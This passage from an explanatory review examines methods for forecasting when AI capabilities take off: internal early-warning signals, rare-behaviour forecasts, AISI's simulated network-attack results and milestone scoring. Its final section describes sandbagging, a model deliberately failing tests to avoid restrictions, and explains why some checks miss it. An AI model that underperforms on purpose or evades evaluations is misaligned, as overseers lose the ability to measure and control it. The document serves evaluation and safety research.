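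In the original 30 models, copying improved slightly before it took off, but the timing of this early improvement was unrelated to the timing of take-off (a rank correlation of −0.03). At least in this case, that is discouraging for methods that sample answers or score their probability, although the attention head did give information about when take-off would happen.

### When the recipe changes

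The fixed lead of 975 steps did not hold when the training settings changed. Halving the learning rate made the gap between alarm and take-off 2.27 times as long, and halving the batch size made it 2.35 times as long. Looking back over 80 runs, Howe found that the alarm came after about 84% of the time to take-off, whatever the settings.

Howe then replaced the fixed lead with a range, between 1.11 and 1.36 times the alarm step, and tested it on five runs with a new learning rate. All five took off within the range. But this rule is much less precise than the first. After an alarm at step 6,000, it predicts take-off between steps 6,660 and 8,160, so the remaining wait could be anywhere from 660 to 2,160 steps. Howe has no tested explanation for why the fraction is 84%, and it could differ for another skill or type of network.

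### A language built to mislead

Measuring false alarms requires runs in which the skill never develops. Howe made some by removing all repetition from the training data, which leaves nothing for an induction head to learn, and others by using single-layer networks, which can't hold the two-step circuit. The alarm didn't go off in any of these 15 runs.

This was an easy test, because in that language a previous-token head is of little use without repetition. Howe therefore built a second language in which the preceding token directly helps to predict the next one, so a previous-token head is useful whether or not induction is possible. In ten runs where Howe had blocked induction, the head passed the threshold every time, between steps 650 and 4,400, so all ten alarms were false.

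A combined rule did better. It raises an alarm only if the previous-token score and a small improvement in copying appear at the same evaluation. Each sign alone gave false alarms, but the combination gave none in the ten blocked runs.

| Alarm | Language | Rank correlation with take-off | Median lead (steps) | False alarms in blocked runs without repetition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token head | simple | 0.977 | 975 | 0 of 10 |
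| Previous-token head | misleading | not given | not given | 10 of 10 |
| Combined rule | misleading | 1.000 | 1,900 | 0 of 10 |
| Early rise of the induction head itself | misleading | 0.988 | 550 | 0 of 10 |

Zero false alarms in ten runs is compatible with a true rate of up to about 26%. Howe counts 33 blocked runs in total without a false alarm from the appropriate rule, which lowers the limit to about 9% if they all count as the same kind of test. The combined rule also loses part of the method's appeal, because it waits until copying has improved a little, and by then a sufficiently fine test of the model's output would have picked up something too.

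The simple rule's failure shows more generally that a model may develop a component needed for a dangerous skill because it is useful for many harmless ones. Without blocked runs, the simple rule would have had a perfect record, and Howe could easily have published it.

Howe wrote down the rules and expected results before each set of runs and stored them with timestamps in a public code repository. This makes the findings somewhat more credible, particularly since the paper reports several failed predictions. But Howe controls the repository, and no independent registry holds the plans. The idea that the alarm comes at 84% of the wait arose only after Howe had seen the data, so only the five later runs properly test it.

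The scope is also narrow, as all the scored forecasts of induction concern two-layer models trained on artificial text. Howe also looked at public language models and found the same order. In OLMo-2, the previous-token head was present after 1 billion tokens of training, while the copying skill was absent. The skill had appeared by the checkpoint at 21 billion tokens, but the gap between those checkpoints is far too wide to give a useful lead time. Five Pythia models all took off at the same public checkpoint, around 2.1 billion tokens, so there were no differences in timing to forecast.

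### Random between runs, predictable within one

These results seem to contradict Baherwani and colleagues, who found that skills appear at widely different points in Pythia runs that differ only by seed. *Why Language Model Capabilities Emerge Randomly*, a blog post on the same findings, says that nobody can predict exactly when a capability will appear, even within a single run.

The timing of a take-off can be random before training starts and still become predictable later. In the two-factor model, suppose a skill starts at 0.0001 of its full strength in one run and at 0.00001 in another. If the straight line rises by 2 every thousand steps, the skill reaches half strength after about 4,600 steps in the first run and 5,800 in the second. Somebody who doesn't know the starting values can't tell the runs apart before training. But a precise reading at step 2,000 would show that the first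 run has about 2,600 steps to go and the second 3,800, because the reading reflects the effect of the random seed.

Something must be building up between the appearance of the previous-token head and that of the induction head, because the wait is far too regular for blind search. In Howe's first 30 runs, the alarm came 825 to 1,125 steps before the take-off. If the induction head instead appeared by pure luck once the previous-token head existed, with the same chance at every step and an average wait of 975 steps, a tenth of the runs would take off within about 100 steps of the alarm and another tenth would need more than 2,200. No reading taken inside the network could remove that kind of randomness.

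The training settings narrow down the date even earlier, before training begins. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads* relates the formation of these heads to properties of the training text, such as how often pairs of neighbouring tokens recur and how reliably they do. This kind of forecast is the same for every seed, so measuring the previous-token head during training adds the information specific to each run.

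We can't tell from the Pythia results whether other skills have such a precursor, because Baherwani and colleagues didn't test any advance signal and their checkpoints are too far apart to reveal a short lead. In the digit-repetition task, a previous-token pattern and a copying pattern both became visible between the same two checkpoints, so one may have formed several hundred steps before the other, or they may have formed together.

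In one of their experiments on artificial tasks, a transformer had to compute 16 output bits, each the parity of three of the 16 input bits. It learned the output bits one at a time, in an order that varied with the seed. For the output bit they examined most closely, two attention heads narrowed their focus to the relevant inputs during the same short window in which the loss for that bit fell to zero. The change in attention was part of the take-off, so watching it would have given little or no warning.

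Attention was clearly what held these models back. On a harder version of the task with eight relevant bits, a model made almost no progress in 10,000 steps. When Baherwani and colleagues added a bias towards the correct attention pattern, it learned the task in under 1,000. Their transplants of attention patterns in Pythia support the same conclusion. But both interventions require the right pattern, which in Pythia comes from a model that has already taken off. They show what was missing from the earlier model, but not when it would have arrived.

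Baherwani and colleagues also found that different examples of the same copying task take off at different times in one model. In the 410-million-parameter runs, the important heads for two examples overlapped by 23% on average, compared with about 5% for heads picked at random. The examples therefore share part of a mechanism, but a warning with a single date for "copying" wouldn't be right for all of them.

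### Measures that need no known circuit

For most skills, nobody knows the circuit behind them or its precursor, so several researchers have looked for changes in the network that would signal a take-off in any skill.

Xu (2026), in *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*, uses the order of training steps. From the current weights, one takes a step on a batch of examples A and then on a batch B. One then goes back and does B first and A second. If the slopes hardly change from place to place, both routes end at nearly the same weights. The commutator defect measures how far apart they end:

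defect = distance between the two end points / (length of step A × length of step B)

The alarm goes off when the median of five such measurements exceeds both 20 and ten times its initial value. Xu tried this on SCAN, in which a model translates commands such as "jump twice" into actions, and on a task in which a model works out how deeply nested each bracket in a sequence is. Twelve of 13 SCAN runs grokked, and the alarm went off before grokking in 11 of them. On the bracket task, it went off before grokking in all 15 runs that grokked.

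At slow learning rates, the alarm went off after only 3–10% of the wait for take-off, a far longer lead than Howe's. But an alarm this early is a poor guide to when take-off will happen. An alarm at step 3,000 could mean take-off anywhere from step 30,000, if 10% of the wait has passed, to step 100,000, if only 3% has.

Xu also fits a formula to the SCAN runs:

lead = 0.149 × (take-off step)^1.18

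Much of the close fit (R² of 0.990) is automatic. When the alarm comes near the start of a run, the lead is almost the same number as the take-off step, so the two rise together. The formula also can't hold for long runs. Beyond about 39,000 steps, it gives a lead longer than the run itself, and Xu's slowest run took about 115,000 steps to grok. A forecaster couldn't use the formula directly, because it requires the take-off step as an input.

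False alarms are a greater problem. The companion paper, *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking* (2026), reports that the defect also grows in runs that never generalise, including runs without weight decay. It concludes that the defect can show that the network is reorganising but not whether grokking will follow. Xu does show that the defect contributes to grokking, since changes to training that increased it made grokking about 32% faster on SCAN and 50% faster on the bracket task.

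In *Anatomy of Capability Emergence*, Billa (2026) compared five general measures on eight tasks, from copying to multiplication, in models with 405,000 to 85 million parameters. RankMe, which estimates how many dimensions a network's internal activations effectively occupy, changed before the skill appeared more often than the other four measures did. If the activations spread equally over four directions, RankMe is 4. If 97% of the spread lies along one direction and 1% along each of the other three, it is about 1.2.

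In the smallest model, RankMe changed before the skill appeared in 86% of cases, with a median lead of about 700 steps. Multiplication took off at step 44,500 in that model, so a 700-step lead there would be less than 2% of the wait. In the second-largest model, RankMe changed first in only 25% of cases overall, but still in 75% of cases for the hard tasks. The local learning coefficient, which estimates the loss landscape's complexity, never changed first in 24 cases. A measure of the landscape's overall curvature changed first in 17%.

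A measurement can change before a take-off without being much use for predicting it. Billa found that RankMe collapses within the first 200 steps on every task, so it changes before every late take-off. A harder test was whether it could predict which of two tasks a model would learn first. RankMe was right for 88% of pairs with one easy and one hard task, but anyone could have guessed the order from the task descriptions. For pairs of easy tasks, it was right only 27% of the time, which is worse than chance. When the order of two tasks reversed between model sizes, it correctly predicted the direction of the change 26% of the time.

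Every model in the main experiment eventually learned every task, so the study can't provide a false-alarm rate. In Pythia, the early signal for individual skills disappeared. RankMe changed after the skill in the 160-million-parameter model and gave mixed results in the 410-million-parameter model. Billa suggests that ordinary text trains many overlapping skills at once, which blurs the signal for each, and says the contribution is "not a prediction tool".

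Howe found something similar with general measures in 466 grokking runs. At first, one measure that needed no labelled examples gave a median lead of 34,200 steps, but on fresh runs it raised alarms for networks that never generalised. It had mostly been detecting the changes Howe made to the training process to speed up or delay grokking.

The overall size of the weights, another candidate, forecast grokking well in ordinary runs, but its median lead dropped to zero when Howe altered the training in ways that broke the link between weight size and grokking. A forecaster that combined several signals gave a median lead of 10,400 steps, about 60% of the delay, without false alarms from the runs that had learned the wrong structure. It did even worse on the altered runs, because the new training methods disturbed the signals that had prevented false alarms. Developers often change their training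 methods, so a monitor that worked reliably on earlier models could fail on new ones.

A low false-alarm rate doesn't guarantee early warning either. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) tested a monitor for emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow task makes a model misbehave in unrelated situations. The alarm goes off when the predicted rate of such behaviour reaches 6%. Its false-positive rate was only 2.0%, and all five false positives came in runs where the observed rate later crossed 6%. But in the 24 runs where both the predicted and the observed rate crossed 6%, the alarm came before the observed crossing in four, after it in four, and at the same checkpoint in the other 16, so the median lead was zero steps.

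## What warning can be had of dangerous capabilities?

Developers need two kinds of warning about dangerous behaviour. The first concerns a finished model that behaved safely in a thousand tests and will soon answer millions of queries. Its weights stay the same, but a rare failure has more chances to occur. More samples from the model help to forecast such failures. The second concerns the next model, which may do things that no current model can do, however often people ask. To forecast those, developers also need to know how training will change the model.

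### More queries to the same model

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) worked on the first problem in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. For each query, they measured the elicitation probability, the chance that one sampled reply shows a specified behaviour. If a model refuses a harmful request 9,999 times out of 10,000, the elicitation probability of compliance is 0.0001, and a test that samples one reply would almost certainly record a refusal.

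Much of the risk comes from the few queries with the highest elicitation probabilities, so Jones and colleagues forecast how high these will get as the number of queries grows:

1. Measure the elicitation probability p of every test query.
2. Convert it into a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and plot each against the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high.
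4. Fit a straight line and extend it to rarer queries.

Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, the tenth-highest elicitation probability is one in a million and the highest is one in 10,000. Between these two, −ln p falls from 13.8 to 9.2, a factor of two thirds. If the line continues, −ln p shrinks by the same factor with every further tenfold increase in queries:

| Number of queries | −ln p of the worst query | Its elicitation probability |
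|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13.8 | 0.000001 |
| 1,000 | 9.2 | 0.0001 |
| 10,000 | 6.1 | 0.002 |
| 100,000 | 4.1 | 0.017 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.7 | 0.065 |

Hu and colleagues used the same double logarithm for model size. Jones and colleagues base their straight line on extreme value theory, the statistics of record highs. The highest values in a large sample tend towards one of three standard distributions, and Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel distribution, which gives a straight line on this scale.

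Many small risks can also add up. In the example, if users send 100,000 queries and get one reply to each, the chance that at least one reply shows the behaviour is about 10%, although the worst single query has only a 1.7% chance of producing it.

To test the forecasts, Jones and colleagues had a language model write 100,000 requests for information about each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances. They used 100, 500 or 1,000 of the requests to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. A log-normal baseline, which fits one curve to all the sampled requests rather than just the top ten, was too low 72% of the time.

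The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. If this average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the 28% that missed were wrong by a typical factor of at least 3,000. A developer who sees only one forecast can't tell whether it is one of the misses.

In most of these experiments, Jones and colleagues computed the probability of one particular harmful reply, which has the same weakness as scoring a single reference answer. In a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, they sampled 100 replies to each query, or 500 where the behaviour was very rare. The forecasts in that experiment were right 75% of the time about whether the highest elicitation probability would exceed one half.

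### Queries of a kind the test did not contain

The method assumes that users will send the same kinds of queries as the testers did. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) tested the method when some kinds of queries are rare. They used real user prompts marked as toxic and scored the probability that the reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters.

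Suppose one query in 10,000 is of an unusual kind that the model handles badly. A test of 1,000 queries will contain none of these 90% of the time, while 90,000 queries from users will contain about nine. When the test contains none, its ten highest scores all come from ordinary queries and carry no information about the unusual ones. Forecasting from those scores has the same problem as extending an early trend in model size past the point where a second mechanism overtakes the first.

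Schwarzer and Niekum also help explain why Jones and colleagues' forecasts were usually too high. When a forecaster fits a line to ten scores in this way, chance alone makes the line too steep on average. So the forecasts tend to overestimate the risk if the test queries are representative, but underestimate it if a risky kind of query is missing.

Their remedy is to fine-tune the model so that a forecast made from a small test set matches the results on a large deployment set. They made many such pairs of sets by repeatedly splitting a large collection of inputs. In two artificial settings, this reduced the squared forecast error on new inputs by a factor of 14 to 60. But the collection has to contain the rare kind of input, so the method offers little protection against a kind that nobody has thought of.

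Sampling many replies to each request can reveal behavior that a model's most likely reply doesn't show. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful requests to five models that their developers had trained to refuse. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.6% of the requests in its most likely reply. For 74% of the requests, at least one of 10,000 sampled replies complied. For Olmo-3-7B, the figures were 0.3% and 17.9%.

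An automatic judge decided which replies were harmful, and at this scale even rare mistakes could distort the results. If it wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 10,000, about 63% of requests would appear to have produced a harmful one. The result for Olmo-3-7B was much lower, so the judge can't have erred that often on that model's replies, but it might have on another model's.

Angell and colleagues also describe a way to estimate such small probabilities with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. They found that harmless rewording of a request could change its elicitation probability by several orders of magnitude, so a precise estimate for one wording is a poor guide to the probability for another. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) notes that OpenAI's simulation of deployment, which estimates how often a behaviour will occur, also loses resolution when the behaviour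 is rare enough.

These forecasts are of limited use for the next model. A model that usually refuses a request may already have the knowledge, so its rare compliance is better evidence about its refusal training than about a growing skill. Behaviour that only the best of 100,000 prompts draws out of one model may be common in its successor. Jones and colleagues did not test this, since they made every forecast for a model whose weights stayed fixed.

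### Halfway through a simulated attack

Long tasks with many steps look better suited to forecasting a future model's abilities, because a model can make progress without finishing. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has built a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which it estimates would take a human about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026, reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, completed 16 steps on average. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed 22 on average and was the first model to finish all 32, which it did in three of its ten attempts.

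A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed the first simulation in six of ten attempts and a second, which no model had solved before, in three of ten.

An average of 16 out of 32 sounds like a model with half the job still ahead of it. But the same average can come from very different sets of runs:

| How the runs end | Average steps | Runs that finish |
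|---|---|---|
| Every run stops after step 16 | 16 | 0% |
| Each step succeeds 95.3% of the time, and a run ends at its first failure | 16 | 22% |
| Half the runs fail at the first step and the other half finish | 16 | 50% |

The middle row is the product of steps from the first section. If all steps are equally hard, a model that completes half the steps on average should already finish more than one run in five.

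Opus 4.6 made ten attempts and finished none. If the true completion rate were 22%, all ten attempts would fail about 9% of the time, so this result doesn't rule out the scenario in the middle row. Knowing where each attempt stopped would settle much more, but AISI published only the averages and, in a graph, the range between the worst and best runs.

The results for the first version of Mythos Preview suggest that the steps are not equally hard. Its ten runs averaged 22 steps, or 220 in total, and the three complete runs account for 96 of those. The other seven therefore averaged about 18 steps, hardly more than Opus 4.6. If the steps were equally hard, the failed runs should have averaged only 13 or 14. One explanation is that there is a difficult stretch somewhere past the middle, and that the model sometimes got through it and then usually finished. Ten runs are too few to be confident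 of this.

The assumption that a run ends at its first failure is also too strict, because a model can retry a step until its token budget runs out. AISI found that models were still completing additional steps as they approached the limit of 100 million tokens.

Even so, in this example only a small improvement in the success rate per step separates a half-finished attack from frequent success. Under the assumptions of the middle row, an average of 22 steps requires a success rate per step of 97.6%, and a completion rate of 60% requires 98.4%. To go from the Opus 4.6 average to the later Mythos result, a model's failure rate per step would only have to fall from 4.7% to 1.6%. A forecaster who waited for the average number of steps to approach 32 would have reacted too late.

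A tester could get more warning from the same runs by recording how often each step succeeds among the runs that reach it. If nearly every run fails at one step, the tester should focus the forecast on that step. These records also help to interpret a score of zero. In AISI's April test, Mythos Preview failed the second simulation, which concerns industrial control systems, but it got stuck in the ordinary computer network that came before them. The failure therefore provided little evidence about its skill with industrial systems.

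### How fast the trends moved

AISI also tracks the length of cybersecurity tasks that models can complete with 80% reliability, measured by how long human experts need. In November 2025, it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had revised the estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then clearly exceeded both trends, and AISI could not say whether they were exceptions or the start of a faster trend.

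The February estimate had looked robust because leaving out any single model kept the doubling time between 4.1 and 5.0 months. The trend therefore didn't depend on any one past model, but the next model might still depart from it. AISI says it can't tell from its evidence when AI will reach any particular capability threshold.

The test also had few tasks left that were difficult for the best models. Mythos Preview completed the six longest every time, and GPT-5.5 did so nearly every time. A test that is too easy doesn't show differences among the most capable models, just as a coarse test doesn't show them among the least capable.

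In calendar time, some take-offs have been fairly slow. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, models' success rate on hour-long software tasks rose from less than 5% in late 2023 to more than 40% about two years later. Others were faster. No model could complete AISI's expert-level hacking challenges before April 2025, and a year later Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of attempts.

### Scoring a task by its milestones

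If a model never finishes a dangerous task, testers can still estimate its chance of success by testing the parts separately. *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (Phuong et al., Google DeepMind, 2024) proposes two ways to do this. In the milestone method, testers start the model at the beginning of each stage and multiply the success rates, as in the shortcut for long agent tasks.

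The other method, expert best-of-N, is for stages where the model makes no progress. At every step, the model proposes several next actions, and the tester ranks them by how likely the model was to write them. A human expert then picks the highest-ranked action that would make progress. If the expert picks the action at rank i, the method counts this as log₂(i(i + 1)) bits of help. More bits mean that the model was further from succeeding alone. Multiplying 1/(i(i + 1)) over all the steps gives a success probability.

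Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, checked both methods on ten tasks that models could sometimes complete, which let them measure the true success rate. They ran each task 100 times from start to finish and sampled each milestone 100 times. When they counted a full run as successful only if it passed every milestone in the prescribed order, the true rate fell outside the milestone method's 97.5% confidence interval on only one task.

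When Højmark and colleagues counted every run with the right final answer, the true rate lay outside the interval on seven of the ten tasks, and the milestone estimates were consistently too low. Models had found ways to reach the answer that skipped or reordered the milestones. The researchers had deliberately chosen tasks whose parts follow in sequence. The error is probably larger on more open-ended tasks, and it is dangerous because it understates what models can do.

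The estimate could still show a trend if it were too low by a constant factor. But stronger models may find more ways around the milestones than weaker ones, in which case the estimate would fall further below the true value as the danger grows. Testers can look for this by comparing the two ways of counting as soon as a model completes an easier task of the same type.

Expert best-of-N did worse. Its estimates were far too low throughout and had little relation to the true success rates. This is partly because the formula halves the estimate at every step, even if the model's first proposal is always right. A model that would complete ten easy steps without help gets an estimated success rate of about one in 1,000, and splitting the same work into twenty steps lowers it to about one in a million.

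The record of where the expert had to intervene may be more useful than the probability calculated from it. If an earlier model needed help at six points and its successor needs it at one, only one obstacle remains, whatever probability the formula gives. That is a reason to watch the obstacle closely, though we can't tell from the record how long it will last.

### What forty failures allow

*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) calculates how much reassurance a model's failure on every attempt at every milestone gives once the model can try many times. It uses a task from Phuong and colleagues with four milestones. Two early Gemini models failed all ten unaided attempts at each milestone. The paper calculates how many attempts, each a single try at one milestone, the agent could make before its chance of completing the task might exceed 1%, at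 a confidence level of 97.5%.

The amount of warning depends on how much progress the agent loses when it fails. If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, the record covers up to 169 attempts by a simple bound and 185 by a more exact computation. If the agent keeps the milestones it has passed, the record covers only ten.

The difference between an agent that keeps its progress and one that has to start over is easy to reproduce. Forty failures with no successes are compatible with a success rate of up to 8.8% at each milestone. At that rate, an agent that has to pass all four milestones in a row succeeds about once in 16,600 tries. An agent that keeps its progress needs only four successes in total across its attempts, and has a 0.8% chance of getting them in ten attempts and a 1.2% chance in eleven.

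Many real agents can save files and resume work, so their progress often survives a failure. For these agents, a test record with no successes rules out surprisingly little. More attempts per milestone would help, but when progress is retained, doubling the number of attempts the developer wants to cover roughly doubles the number of failures testers need to collect.

The calculation also assumes that the success rate at a milestone is never higher than the measured rate, whatever happened earlier in the campaign. This assumption fails if successes at different milestones share a hidden cause. Suppose an agent finds a certain idea in one campaign out of 20, and that idea lets it pass all four milestones. Each milestone has a success rate of 5% when tested separately, but the agent completes all four 5% of the time, rather than the 0.0006% found by multiplying the rates. Tests from prepared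 starting points can't reveal this because they measure each milestone separately.

### How much lead time is enough

A warning is useful only if it comes early enough to act on, so it matters how often developers test their models. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* of May 2024 aimed for early-warning tests at every sixfold increase in effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better methods. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* of October 2024 called for a new assessment at every fourfold increase. Both documents also set testing intervals based on months of further fine-tuning. Both companies have since revised their policies.

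The best comparison from research is the lead that Snell and colleagues gained by fine-tuning. If a developer tests at fixed multiples of compute, a test may fall inside this window or miss it. For a take-off at a random point between tests, the chances are:

| Skill test | Longest lead in compute | Chance that fourfold testing catches it | Chance that sixfold testing catches it |
|---|---|---|---|
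| CommonsenseQA | 1.9-fold | 46% | 36% |
| CoLA | 2.3-fold | 60% | 46% |
| GSM8K | 3.9-fold | 98% | 76% |
| MMLU | 4.3-fold | 100% | 81% |

These chances are optimistic because they are based on the longest lead for each test and assume that every forecast inside the window is correct and that raw compute is equivalent to effective compute. A take-off may also count as caught when the warning comes only the day before.

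Developers also need time to prepare, for example by securing the model's weights or building better safeguards against misuse. Suppose preparation takes six months and compute quadruples every year, so it doubles while they prepare. If they test at every fourfold increase in compute, the signal may have to be visible at one-eighth of the take-off compute (4 × 2 = 8). None of the four leads is that long. Testing at every doubling reduces the required lead to fourfold, and only the lead for MMLU is long enough.

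Warnings from inside a network leave even less time to respond. In Howe's experiments on induction heads, the alarm came about 84% of the way to the skill's takeoff. At that rate, if a skill takes off on day 60 of a training run, the alarm would come around day 50. Ten days is enough time to stop the run and look more closely, but not to build new security.

A developer can get more warning by reacting to a weaker ability than the one it fears. METR's *Pre-Frontier Safety Framework*, written for developers whose models are still below the frontier, sets cautious thresholds on ordinary benchmarks, and stricter measures take effect when a model crosses one. It also calls for using scaling laws to forecast how much training compute a model would need to exceed the thresholds. This is sensible because scores that are already rising are much easier to forecast than scores on a plateau. However,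 the approach assumes a relation between the benchmark and the dangerous skill, and the skill may take off earlier than that relation implies.

Choosing a good early threshold requires a detailed account of how a model could cause harm and which steps it cannot yet carry out. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer's framework only 11% for risk modelling because it contained no such account. The same developer's framework describes outside experts as critical for early insights into dangerous capabilities. Experts may notice things that no benchmark covers, but their impressions don't show how long it will be before a dangerous capability arrives.

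METR (2024), a research organisation that tests AI models, asked for a continuous and evenly spaced measure of dangerous capabilities instead of a single indicator. The 32-step attack comes closer to this than a pass-or-fail test, but it counts every step equally, however hard the step is. If most steps are easy and two are hard, a model can score 30 out of 32 and still be far from finishing because the hard steps remain, or score 16 and be close because it has already completed them.

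### Missed warnings and false ones

A developer can respond to an early sign of a dangerous capability in stages. It can first draw more samples, have people read the successful answers, or run a fine-tuning test. These steps take little effort and would expose many false alarms. If the signal persists, the developer can restrict access to the model and start on security before deciding whether to delay a release. Jones and colleagues suggest a similar use of their method after release. The developer would track the highest elicitation probability so far and estimate how long deployment can continue at low risk.

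How readily a developer should act on a warning depends on the cost of a false alarm and the cost of missing a real danger. Suppose a precaution costs $10 million and would prevent $2 billion of harm if the capability is about to appear. The precaution is worth taking if the probability of that exceeds 0.5%. By this reasoning, a developer should accept many false alarms for cheap precautions and far fewer for an expensive one, such as a long pause.

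There can be many false alarms because most monitored capabilities are not about to take off. Suppose a developer watches 40 capabilities, two of which will take off before the next round of tests. An alarm that catches 90% of real cases and goes off wrongly in 10% of the others would produce about two correct warnings and four false ones, which is manageable. But the internal measures in Howe's misleading language gave no false alarms in ten test runs, and that result is compatible with an actual false alarm rate of 26%, which would mean about ten false warnings per round. Staff who check ten false warnings for every two real ones will probably start to take warnings less seriously.

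A missed warning can do harm because a developer may treat a forecast of "no take-off yet" as permission to continue. Most of the methods for language models have been tried on capabilities already known to appear, so we don't know how often they would miss an unexpected one. For serious risks, it seems reasonable to take precautions sooner if there is an early signal, but not to delay them if there isn't.

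### Tools and budgets that move the take-off

Every forecast from training assumes that testers and users will run the model in roughly the same way. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) shows how much this assumption matters. The researchers gave up to 12 models between ten and a thousand times the usual number of tokens per task, let them submit repeatedly, and had them summarise earlier work when it grew too long. On several benchmarks, including the cybersecurity ones, scores kept rising well beyond the usual token budget.

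Newer models generally gained more from larger token budgets. A test with a small fixed budget can therefore understate each generation's capabilities by more than the last, making progress look slower than it is. AISI keeps to 2.5 million tokens per task in its long-term comparison because a constant budget makes models comparable, and because success rates without the limit are too high to calculate a trend. But a forecast of danger should use the budget that a determined attacker could afford, so the practical answer is to test with both budgets.

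Better tools can have the same effect overnight. If a tool raises a model's success rate per step from 90% to 95%, its chance of completing 32 equally hard steps rises from 3% to 19% without further training. Training after the main run can also have this effect, as AISI concluded from the second version of Mythos Preview, which finished the simulated attack twice as often as the first. A safety margin measured in pretraining compute doesn't cover either change, which is why the 2024 policies also counted months of fine-tuning progress.

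Testers can allow for this by measuring how much today's best tools and budgets raise the score, and assuming that the next year will bring a similar gain. This correction is crude, but omitting it amounts to assuming that the gain will be zero.

### Tasks nobody wrote

All the methods described so far need a task to measure. PassUntil needs a checker, log-probabilities need a written answer, fine-tuning needs examples, and internal measures need a known circuit. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023) points out that developers often fail to foresee what new models can do, and could give a model a dangerous skill without trying to. It also predicts that the greatest risks will come from several dangerous capabilities combined.

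Combinations of skills are hard to cover in testing because there are so many. Twenty skills can form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three. A developer who tests each of the twenty will see steady progress in all of them but may never write a task that needs three together. Under a multiplicative model, performance rises most steeply on that task.

Existing tasks can also differ from real-world ones in ways that affect when the take-off appears. AISI's simulated networks have no active defenders and don't penalise the model for setting off security alerts. Success on them shows that a model can attack small, weakly defended networks once it has access, but AISI says it can't tell whether Mythos Preview could attack well-defended ones. The take-off on the simulated attack may therefore come well before the take-off on real, defended targets, which would give the developer an early warning.

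### Models that underperform when tested

The methods also assume that a model does its best. A model might do badly on purpose, which researchers often call sandbagging, if it recognised a test and had learned that high scores lead to restrictions. Its scores would stay near zero while the skill kept growing.

Taking more samples does not help if the model deliberately fails every attempt, because 100,000 failures are then no better evidence of inability than ten. The upper limit on the success probability calculated from those failures is still correct, but it applies only to the model's behaviour in tests. Measuring the probability the model assigns to the correct answer is not a safe alternative either, because a model that deliberately answers wrongly will assign that answer a low probability.

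Deliberate underperformance is fairly easy to detect when it is careless. On 100 questions with four options, guessing gives about 25 correct answers, give or take four. A model that gets only ten right must know many of the answers to avoid them. A more careful model would score at the level of guessing, or slightly below its predecessor, and its score alone would not look suspicious.

In separate guidance on testing, METR (2024) recommends checking that a new model is not noticeably worse than earlier ones at basic skills, such as following instructions and using tools in the right format, and testing with whichever version of the model and its supporting software performs best. These measures catch broken setups and general underperformance, but they would miss a model that underperforms only on the dangerous tasks.

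Fine-tuning is the strongest available check because it rewards correct answers directly. It worked best on the password-locked models, but researchers had hidden the skills themselves, so they knew what to look for. A tester who lacks good examples of a dangerous task, or doesn't suspect the skill exists, can't train for it.

Measurements inside a network might still detect a skill that the model does not show, since the circuit for that skill must already exist if the model is to use the skill later. But nobody knows the circuits for most dangerous skills. A more practical sign would be a sudden mismatch between related tests. If a model's programming scores keep rising along their old trend while its scores on simulated attacks level off or fall, the divergence needs an explanation, and deliberate underperformance is one possibility.

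A model's ability to recognise a test and deliberately fail it may also take off abruptly, because it depends on several skills. After that, tests could underestimate every dangerous capability at once, including those that had followed a smooth trend for years.
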